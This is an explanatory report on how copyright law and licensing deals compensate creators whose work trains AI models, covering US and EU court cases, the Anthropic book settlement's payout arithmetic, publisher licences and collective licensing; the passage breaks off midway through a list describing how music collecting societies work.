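# Compensating creators whose work trains AI systems

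## What does copyright law require AI companies to pay for?

Generative AI models are computer systems that produce text, images or music on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta train them on very large collections of human work, including books, journalism, song lyrics, recordings, photographs and ordinary web pages. Most of the people who made those works never gave permission or received any money. Many of them, and many of their publishers, have sued. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight new suits that month.

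Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying it. It covers the wording of a text or the notes of a tune, but not facts, ideas or style, which anyone may use. Training a model involves copying on a huge scale, so the legal dispute is mostly about exceptions to the owner's control. American judges apply a flexible doctrine called fair use. The European Union has a written exception for automated analysis of text and data.

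Broadly, as of December 2026, most judges and court advisers who have considered generative-model training have been willing to allow it without payment. AI companies have lost where they took works from pirate sites, where a model could reproduce the works, or where the product competed directly with the work it came from. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the question.

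### Training and retrieval

A developer collects works by scraping websites, buying and scanning books, or downloading files that someone else has gathered, sometimes illegally. It stores copies, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the text into small pieces called tokens. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token a little more likely next time. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer could then delete its copies of the works, and the model would run exactly as before. The parameters hold mostly general patterns, plus some passages that the model can repeat word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

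The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) separates the copyright questions that can arise from copying works for training, from the model itself, and from the model's output. A company can be liable for one of these and not for another.

Retrieval, unlike training, does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a chatbot about this morning's news, software fetches a few web pages and the model writes an answer using their text. Because the parameters stay the same, the software has to fetch pages again for tomorrow's question.

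The difference between training and retrieval matters a great deal for payment. Training uses millions of works at once, before any user has asked anything, and nobody can identify when a particular article contributed value. Retrieval leaves a log of which page the software fetched and when. A publisher can also stop retrieval by blocking that software, but it cannot remove an article from a model that has already learned from it. So companies license the two separately, and litigants argue about them separately. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. It argued that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

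### Creators, rightsholders and the three decisions

The person who made a work often does not own the copyright. Under US law an employer counts as the author of what its staff write on the job, and novelists, freelancers and musicians commonly sign rights over to a publisher or label. The rightsholder is therefore usually the one who sues or signs a licence, and whether the creator receives any of the money depends on a contract that may well predate generative AI. EU law also gives press publishers a right, separate from copyright, over online use of their publications.

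Under a 2022 Belgian law, authors and performers who have assigned their exclusive rights keep a claim to payment from streaming and content-sharing services. They cannot waive or transfer this claim, and collecting societies, which license many people's works together and distribute the fees, exercise it on their behalf. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify, Meta and the three big record companies have challenged the law. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser to the EU's top court, whose opinions do not bind it), took up the case in November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he accepted in principle that a country may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, but he thought some of Belgium's detailed rules went too far. The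 case concerns streaming, not AI training, but a scheme for AI could separate the two rights in the same way. Without something like this, payments meant for creators may go to their publishers instead.

Who gets the money is only part of the design. Every payment scheme has to make three decisions:

1. What triggers a payment. It could be the copying for training, each retrieval, an output that resembles a work, or simply selling AI services in a country.
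2. How large the total is. The parties can bargain over it, a court can award it, or a legislature can fix a percentage of revenue.
3. How to divide the total. Each work could earn the same amount, or the split could follow length, usage, contracts, or some estimate of how much each work influenced the model.

Whether a company owes payment, how much it owes, and how to divide the money among creators are separate questions. A court can find that a company infringed without deciding what a fair ongoing price would be. A legislature can set a levy at 2% of revenue without knowing how to share it among ten million writers. Copyright litigation is mostly about the first question, where the law is least settled.

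### Fair use in the United States

Fair use permits some copying without permission. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh together, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end from the original. Commercial use counts against the copier, though less so the more transformative the use is.
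2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets stronger protection than factual writing. This factor seldom decides a case.
3. The amount taken. Developers copy whole works, which looks bad for them, but judges have cared more about how much of the work reaches the public.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

In practice the AI cases turn on the first and fourth factors.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the maker of the Claude models. He held that training on their books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup rejected the fair use defense for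 those copies. Anthropic later settled that claim. The liability came from how the company had acquired and stored the books. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book could have trained on them and paid only the purchase price.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, with visible reluctance. He agreed that training was highly transformative. He then set out an argument that the thirteen authors before him had barely made, known as market dilution. Suppose a model learns from romance novels and its users then publish thousands of new ones. None of them copies a sentence from any existing book. Readers still have limited time and money, so human authors sell less, and fewer people find it worthwhile to write. Chhabria thought the fourth factor should count that loss. He did not expect much harm to famous authors and worried more about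 unknown ones who would never get noticed. In many cases, he wrote, developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". The authors lost because they had put in almost no evidence of dilution. (Meta, for its part, offered evidence that a single book hardly changes a model's performance.)

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York Times litigation, contains the most detailed argument against market dilution and supports OpenAI on training. The department argues that a judge must assess each use separately. On its view, a copy made to train a model is not shown to the public, so it cannot replace anything in the market. An article's owner can sue over a later output that reproduces the article, but not over one that merely belongs to the same genre, because nobody owns a genre. The department adds that Joan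 Didion, as a teenager, typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway for every piece she published.

Chhabria had already answered a version of the Didion point in his ruling. He thought teaching a person to write was nothing like building a product that lets anyone produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. That seems right as economics, but it is harder to say whether it is right as copyright law. The law has never protected authors from new competitors who copy nothing, and Chhabria himself acknowledged that dilution had never before made the difference in a case. The US Copyright Office did appear to endorse a similar theory in a May 2025 report, though the US Department of Justice says the report deserves no deference. The main issue in the American cases is whether harm from outputs that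 copy nothing counts against the copying done for training. If it does, authors can win with better evidence than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs brought. Otherwise, they will mostly have to show pirated sources, lost licence fees or outputs that reproduce their words.

### An appeal about a search engine

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rightsholder, in a case that looks quite different from the ones about chatbots. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that contains headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A startup, Ross Intelligence, wanted to build a rival search tool. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and that Ross then obtained the material through another company, LegalEase. Ross trained its tool on memos that drew on the headnotes.

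Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025, revisiting a 2023 decision that had left most of the dispute for trial. He found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse the copying. On the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market effect, he considered both the market for legal research and a market for data to train AI tools. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), he held that an effect on a "potential market for AI training data is enough".

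On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed Thomson Reuters' copyright win over Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case" and, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, made a point of saying that it was not a generative AI case. Ross's tool answered users' legal questions by returning existing judicial opinions rather than writing text. People pay Westlaw for the same service, and Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had marketed its tool as a cheaper replacement, so finding harm did not require a theory of dilution.

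Commentators disagree about how far the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry companies being sued over generative AI. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the Authors Alliance, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling probably matters less for training a general-purpose model than Madigan suggests, because such a model does many things that no single book or newspaper does. Retrieval is more exposed, because a chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question about the news does something close to the newspaper's own job.

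### The New York Times case

The largest test is pending before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have since joined the consolidated proceedings. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on the undisputed facts without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. Both numbers can be correct because the publishers counted material used as input to the models, while OpenAI counted copied text in their output.

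The publishers filed their opposition on 23 October. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that training and retrieval both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. They also say that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news content to generalize. This second argument helps to show that the copying was unjustified, but it is risky for anyone who wants to be paid for training data because it also suggests that the articles were worth little to the model.

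Stein had not ruled by 2 November and seems not to have ruled by the start of December. The Justice Department's statement does not bind him.

### Europe

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a company working for profit, to copy works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The two main conditions are that the copier has lawful access to the work and that the rightsholder has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Copying is therefore free by default, and a rightsholder who wants to be paid has to opt out first and then negotiate.

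Legislators wrote that definition before chatbots existed, and whether it covers generative training has been in doubt ever since. The question reached the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and then reproduced them in Gemini's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He still gave his view, provisional in places, that training involves reproducing works and that the mining exception generally permits it.

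Advocate General Szpunar was less favourable to Google on retrieval. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and on whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He considers Google responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible measures against it. He also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free has implicitly licensed them.

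Like Company may still lose. Its example was a 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a special pool, its dimensions, and criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in Szpunar's view, this answer does not appear to meet the test. If the judges follow him, Google could reduce what it owes by having Gemini stick to bare facts and avoid paywalled content, but publishers would still lose readers to those answers.

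German courts have been tougher on AI companies, at least where models memorise works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German artists. It found that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and that both the memorised copy and the output infringed copyright. The law firm Hannes Snellman reports that the court refused to apply the mining exception because a model that can reproduce works goes beyond analysing them. At the end of July 2026 GEMA also won a case against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Suno judgment is not final and OpenAI's appeal is pending, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

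The Suno case also shows how national borders complicate copyright cases. Suno trained its model in the United States, so the Munich judges applied American law to the training and spent some 30 pages on fair use. They found that Suno had circumvented download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube, and they held it liable for both the training and the outputs. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which still stores music even though the copy is imperfect. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

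Szpunar's opinion and the Munich judgments are probably compatible, with training generally free but memorised copies infringing copyright. That would be an odd basis for payment, because models tend to memorise works that appear many times in their training data. Companies would pay for hit songs and much-quoted texts, while an obscure poet whose work appeared in the data once would get nothing.

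### What an unsettled law does to prices

No company pays for a licence it does not need. A developer that wants to use a publisher's archive in its next model has three options. It can buy a licence. It can use the archive without one, and accept some chance of losing in court. Or it can leave the archive out and make do with other data. The most it should pay for the licence is

*a* + min(*p* × *D* + *c*, *s*)

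Here *p* is the probability that a court finds infringement, *D* is the cost of losing, *c* is the legal cost a licence avoids, and *s* is the cost of doing without the archive. The term *a* stands for anything that comes only with the deal, such as a live feed or articles behind a paywall.

Suppose losing would cost $400 million, the chance of losing is 25% and the legal bill is $20 million. The legal risk is then worth $120 million. If an appeals court rules for another AI company and the chance of losing drops to 5%, the risk for the same archive falls to $40 million, even though the journalism hasn't changed. If the developer could replace the archive for $15 million, the ceiling is $15 million (plus *a*) in either case. But a developer can't leave the archive out of a model it has already trained, so only the legal risk counts for that model. This is one reason settlements over past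 training can be much larger than licences for future training.

An AI company that loses a copyright case in the United States can owe very large damages. Owners who registered their works in time can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the minimum rate, 10.8 million articles come to $8.1 billion. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If each day's newspaper counts as one work, the total falls by a factor of about a hundred, which is why the publishers insist that damages be counted per article.

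Licensing deals also influence the law. Bibas counted harm to a potential market in training data. Alsup and Chhabria refused to, and Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, because a rightsholder loses a licence fee only if the law entitled it to one. Still, the more licences companies sign, the easier it becomes to argue that such a market exists. An AI company that buys a licence to avoid a claim from one rightsholder may therefore slightly increase its legal risk from other rightsholders.

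Publishers could still sell some content to AI companies even if they lost completely on fair use. The U.S. Department of Justice itself notes that they have signed, and can keep signing, deals for real-time, paywalled and proprietary content. These remaining sales are the *a* in the formula, and most of them involve retrieval. Winning on fair use would not guarantee publishers a good price. Szpunar assumes that press publishers can bargain with Google, but Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on Google for readers is poorly placed to refuse its terms.

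Individual creators are in an even weaker position. An illustrator with no registered copyrights and no money for a lawyer poses almost no legal risk to an AI company, so the company gains almost no legal protection by buying a licence, however much its model learned from the illustrator's pictures.

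## How much have AI companies paid, and for what?

The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit over pirated books it had downloaded. Other AI companies have bought licences from news publishers, academic presses, record labels and websites such as Reddit. These licences give permission for future use and often include a supply of content. The best-known deals are worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

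### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion pays for

Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

Alsup had already ruled that training on the three plaintiffs' books was fair use, so only the piracy claim was heading for trial. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for writers, explains that he then allowed the three to represent a much larger group of rightsholders, known as a class, for that claim only. Statutory damages start at $750 per work, and the class covered 482,460 books, so an ordinary loss at trial would have cost Anthropic at least $362 million. The maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 per work, would have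 brought the total to $72 billion. The settlement comes to about $3,100 per listed book, roughly four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

In return, rightsholders gave up their claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed books, including downloading them and training on them. They kept any claims about AI outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic received no licence. It must destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them, and it would need another source, such as printed copies it had bought, to train on the same books in future.

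Anthropic told the court that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is right, its $1.5 billion payment to authors, the biggest in this field, has little to do with what any book contributed to a product. News reports, however, tend to describe the money as payment for training. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, says authors are being paid because Anthropic used pirated copies to train Claude.

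Some objectors wanted the settlement to include licensing schemes, require Claude to credit its sources, or make Anthropic delete its models. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond what the case could deliver. So the settlement sets no price for future training, and an author whose book is published in 2027 can expect no payment from it.

### Which books qualified

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis in 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Many were duplicates. Many others failed the eligibility rules, which required a book to have:

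- an ISBN or ASIN, the identifying numbers that the book trade and Amazon use
- a US copyright registration within five years of first publication
- a registration date either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication

The lawyers used these rules to compile a Works List, and only books on the list count. The registration rules reflect the timing conditions for statutory damages. An author whose book doesn't meet those conditions would have to prove an actual loss from one pirated copy, perhaps the price of one book.

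Registration is an American formality that publishers usually handle, so under these rules an author could lose money through a publisher's oversight. On the blog Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update* reproduces a complaint from a novelist whose publisher failed to register three of her books. She gets nothing for those, and the publisher takes half the money for the two it did register. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost in this way, according to the Authors Guild.

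Foreign publishers had a similar problem, and several Italian ones, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class. Martínez-Olguín refused, pointing out that owners of unlisted books keep all their claims and can still sue. But without statutory damages, few of those claims would cover a lawyer's bill.

Owners of listed books responded in unusually large numbers. By 16 April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Writer Beware cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. The administrator had found contact details through publishers, authors' groups and commercial databases, and sent notices to more than half a million potential claimants. Only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works, arrived on time.

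The court received 54 objections or comments. Many objectors thought $3,000 a book was too low when the law allows up to $150,000. Judge Martínez-Olguín answered that the class could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that even a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the court would not hear.

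A few rightsholders hope to get a better result by suing on their own. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who first heard of the settlement the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge allowed her late request to opt out.

### From $1.5 billion to one author's cheque

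The lawyers for the class first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later cut their request to 12.5%. Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall. She took the value of their hours at normal rates, about $27.1 million, and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward the risk and the result. She awarded them $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund. The novelist Courtney Milan then calculated the amount left for each book, and Writer Beware published her calculation. The table uses her figures and adds the author's share.

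| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Left for rightsholders | $1,377,538,692 |
| Per work, with 440,490 works claimed | about $3,127 |
| Author's half under the default split | about $1,564 |

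Each book receives the same amount, regardless of its sales, length or usefulness to a model. Equal shares are crude, but they cost little to administer, and they suit a claim about copying because Anthropic downloaded each book in much the same way. Money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants. If owners had claimed every listed work, each work would have received about $2,855.

The author's share depends on who controls the rights. Publishers belong to the class because an exclusive licence makes the publisher the legal owner of the licensed rights. The author keeps a "beneficial" interest through royalties. For trade and university press books, the default is an even split between author and publisher. Co-authors divide the author's half, so each of two co-authors would get about $782. An author who self-published, or whose rights have reverted, gets the full $3,127. Educational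 books have no default because their contracts vary too much, so claimants must rely on the contract's terms. Either side can also reject the default for a trade or university press book. If the two sides cannot agree, a court-appointed special master decides, with no appeal.

Many authors resent the publishers' half because authors wrote the books and some publishers have already earned back everything they paid out. But half is more than an author normally receives from the sale of a copy, and publishing contracts commonly divide money from infringement suits equally. Still, the default split favours large publishers in total. Bloomsbury, the London-listed publisher, has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million at $1,500 each.

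### Have the payments begun?

Authors have received only the first part of the money Anthropic owes them. The company agreed to pay in four instalments: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026, and $450 million by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it reached funding milestones. It seems to have met that last condition within weeks of the first payout. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), the company's stock market listing made the final instalment due within 30 days.

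The first distribution went ahead despite attempts to appeal, which could have delayed it. Around the 19 August deadline, law firms that the court had excluded from the fee award filed two appeals, both about fees. One class member tried to appeal later that month, after the deadline.

According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026), the two sides told the court in October that class members kept asking how the money would be split between co-claimants. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website listed 20 November as the deadline for disputing an allocation and the week of 23 November for paying about 70% of each award. Payments for disputed books will come in a later round. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that payments of $2,203.56 per work had begun arriving that week. An author on the default split would therefore have received half,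 about $1,102, with perhaps $470 to come.

Bloomsbury has confirmed receiving £7.2 million (about $9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*. At half of $2,203.56 per title, that would cover about 8,400 titles, well short of the 14,087 on the list. Bloomsbury has not explained the gap, but disputes, unclaimed books and academic titles with other splits could all contribute to it.

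### How licensing deals set a price

Licensing deals are harder to examine because most contracts are secret. The known figures come from company filings, leaks and press reports. Buyers and sellers have tried several pricing methods.

The simplest deal is a lump sum for an archive. Wiley, an academic publisher, told investors in early 2024 that it had earned $23 million by giving a large technology company access to previously published books for training. The Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in July 2023 without disclosing a price. A lump sum suits training because the buyer mainly needs the files once, but the seller earns nothing more if the model turns out to be very valuable.

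In May 2024 Informa, the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay it more than $10 million for initial access to its data, followed by recurring payments from 2025 to 2027. The agreement was non-exclusive and limited how much text Microsoft's products could reproduce word for word. Two months later Informa said it expected more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024.

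News publishers more often charge an annual fee. A deal announced in May 2024 lets OpenAI use current and archived articles from News Corp's newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, to answer users' questions and improve its products. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That figure includes credits for OpenAI's technology, which are worth less to News Corp than cash unless it would have bought the technology anyway.

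The New York Times signed its first generative-AI licence with Amazon in May 2025, while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa assistant and train its own models on the articles. The deal also covers recipes and the sports site The Athletic. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1% of the Times Company's revenue.

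Reddit disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that in January 2024 it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total. The licences last two to three years, and Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of the total in the first year. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. Reddit's users wrote the posts and keep whatever copyright they have in them, but the licence fees go to Reddit.

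HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns, sold training rights to individual books. In November 2024 the writer Daniel Kibblesmith published an offer of $2,500 to let a technology company train on one of his books for three years. HarperCollins would keep another $2,500. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft. Authors could refuse, and Kibblesmith did. The licence limited how much the model could reproduce to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book.

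Music companies have mostly made deals with firms they were suing. Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. Universal said its deal included a "compensatory legal settlement" alongside licences for a new service. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. Warner said its artists could choose whether to let users generate music with their voices and names. None of the companies published a price, but Bloomberg had reported in June 2025 that the major labels were seeking licence fees and small equity stakes in both start-ups. Equity lets a label profit if the AI company succeeds, but equity is much harder to share with a songwriter than a fee attached to a song.

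Revenue sharing ties payment to sales. In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. All participating publishers therefore share $4 per subscriber each month. A publisher's income depends on how many people subscribe and how much they use its articles.

### Paying for each use

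In a lump-sum or annual deal, someone has to guess how useful the content will be. Payment per use avoids that guess, at least for retrieval, because software can count each request.

Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced a pay-per-crawl system in July 2025. A site owner can let each AI crawler in free, block it, or charge a flat price per request. When a crawler requests a page that carries a charge, Cloudflare's server returns the price with the web status code "402 Payment Required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an offer to pay, or it can include a maximum price in its first request and get the page immediately if the charge is lower. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site owner.

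This makes small transactions possible without a contract, but a flat price per request doesn't reflect how the page is used. An AI company that fetches a page once pays the same whether it uses the page in a single answer, stores it and uses it in a million, or also trains on it. Sites also need a large number of requests to earn a useful amount. At one cent per request, a site needs ten million paid requests to earn $100,000. The system also depends on crawlers identifying themselves honestly, and on site owners being able to block them without losing too much. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for its search index and its AI search summaries, so a publisher that blocked it would have disappeared from Google's results.

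Marketplaces try to base payment on measured use. In November 2025 Neil Vogel, chief executive of People Inc., the publisher of *People* and *Better Homes & Gardens*, called the company's OpenAI licence "all-you-can-eat" and its new arrangement with Microsoft "a la carte", with Microsoft paying for what it used. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a wider marketplace on similar lines, the Publisher Content Marketplace. Publishers set their terms, AI developers choose content for their products to draw on when answering questions, and publishers receive reports on how those products use it. This matches payment to use much better than an annual fee does, although the publisher has to trust the buyer's count.

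### Why the prices are hard to compare

Some of the figures can be put on a rough common footing.

| Payment | Known or reported terms | Reduced price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to News Corp | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | About $50 million a year |
| Amazon to the New York Times | $20–25 million a year | Just under 1% of the seller's revenue |
| AI companies to Reddit | $203 million for two to three years | About 1.2 cents per post or comment |
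| Microsoft to HarperCollins | $5,000 per title for three years | About $1,670 per title per year |
| Anthropic settlement | $1.5 billion, with no licence | About $3,127 per claimed book, once |

The Reddit figure is an average, calculated by dividing the total by the roughly 17 billion posts and comments that the company reported having at the end of 2023. Most of those are short, many are worthless, and nobody would buy them separately. The buyers also wanted the new ones arriving every day.

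News deals raise the same difficulty. Suppose a newspaper receives $25 million a year, publishes 100,000 new articles a year and has ten million in its archive. The buyer pays $250 per new article if it mainly wants today's news, or $2.50 per archived article if it mainly wants the archive. The contract price alone doesn't show which the buyer wants, or how much of the money is for permission to train, permission to quote, a reliable feed or avoiding a lawsuit.

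Books allow the closest comparison. Microsoft offered more per title for a three-year licence than Anthropic paid per title to settle a piracy claim. Microsoft's offer, for HarperCollins books, came in November 2024, before any American judge had ruled that training a chatbot on books was fair use. After Alsup's ruling in June 2025, a developer could hope to train on the same book for the price of a second-hand copy and the cost of scanning it. A publisher seeking $5,000 for training rights today would have to offer more than the right to train, such as clean digital files, unpublished material or protection against a different ruling on appeal.

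### Are companies now paying for retrieval instead of training?

The deals suggest a shift from training AI models to answering users' questions. In 2023 and 2024, the Associated Press, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and HarperCollins sold archives or books, largely for training. News deals from 2025 onwards focus on answers. In January 2025, the French agency AFP agreed to let the chatbot of the AI company Mistral draw on its stories, and in April the Washington Post agreed that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links. That December, Meta made agreements with CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and others for real-time news in its AI assistant. Microsoft built its marketplace around retrieval from the start.

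Traffic data partly supports this. TollBit, which runs a marketplace for access to websites, found that scraping of the average site on its network grew 49% for retrieval bots and 18% for training bots between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Yet Cloudflare calculated in August 2025 that training still accounted for nearly 80% of AI crawling on its own network, up from 72% a year earlier. The two companies monitor different sites and classify bots differently. If Cloudflare's figure is about right, AI companies still wanted training data but were collecting most of it without paying, and were spending their licensing money where a publisher could withhold something they would need later.

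Some licences do cover training, including Amazon's with the Times and the newer music deals, because a song generator has to learn from recordings. AI companies also spend heavily on creating new training material. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, its payments would match the whole Anthropic settlement in under three years. Developers will pay for training data when they cannot simply copy it, but these payments are wages for new work and do not compensate the people whose existing work they copied.

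### Do the deals prove that a market works?

Rightsholders cite these deals as proof that AI companies can license what they use. AI companies reply that a firm facing a lawsuit will pay to end it whether or not it owes anything, so the prices are weak evidence of what the content is worth.

One way to test this is to ask which payments companies would still have made without the legal threat. Anthropic would not have paid its settlement, since it got no content in return. The music settlements are mixed, because Suno and Udio gained licences as well as an end to some of the litigation against them. Reddit's deal with Google is the best example on the rightsholders' side, because Reddit does not own its users' copyrights and so could offer little protection from copyright claims. Google paid for orderly access to a huge, constantly updated source. Most of the price probably reflects the value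 that comes only with the deal, which is *a* in the earlier price formula.

Deals with news publishers may pay for both content and avoiding a lawsuit. Amazon was not a defendant in the New York Times's lawsuit, and it received recipes, sports coverage and new articles for Alexa. But it had also seen the Times spend $10.8 million in one year on litigation over generative AI. Outsiders can't tell how much of Amazon's $20 million to $25 million pays for the content and how much pays for avoiding a lawsuit.

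There seems to be a market for retrieval and for controlled access to data. The evidence for a market in training rights to published work is weaker. Buyers can often get the same text elsewhere, prices are mostly secret, and several of the clearest examples were tied to lawsuits or predate the first fair use rulings.

The market is also limited to a few sellers, because each individually negotiated deal requires lawyers on both sides. That expense makes sense for News Corp but for almost no one else. At Reddit's average price, a blogger with 500 posts would be owed about $6, which is less than either side would spend on legal fees.

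## Can collective licences pay creators who have no deal?

They can, but AI developers have bought very few of them. A collective licence covers many people's works at once, and the collecting society that sells it shares the fee among the people it represents. Songwriters have earned money this way for more than a century. In AI, the approach looks workable for retrieval, where a log records whose pages a company used, but much less workable for training.

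The main advantage of collective licensing is that it requires fewer contracts. If 50 AI developers each negotiated with 4,500 publishers, they would need 225,000 contracts. If each developer and publisher instead signed one contract with a collective licensing society, they would need 4,550. At $10,000 in legal fees per contract, the total would fall from $2.25 billion to $45.5 million. *Licensing in practice* (Faulder, 2021) gives much the same reason for collective licensing in publishing, which brings in money where direct deals would cost too much to arrange. But a society can't make anyone's work more valuable, so the blogger who would be owed $6 at Reddit's average price would still be owed $6, minus the society's costs.

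### How a collecting society works

Music is the usual model. A songwriter can't visit every bar and radio station that plays her songs, so she joins a society such as ASCAP in the United States or STIM in Sweden. The process has six steps:

1. Mandate. The songwriter authorises the society to license public performances of her songs.
2. Repertoire. The society registers each song, its writers and publishers, and their shares. Agreements with foreign societies add songs from abroad.
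3. Tariff. The society sets prices. A radio station might pay a percentage of its revenue, and a bar an amount that depends on its size.
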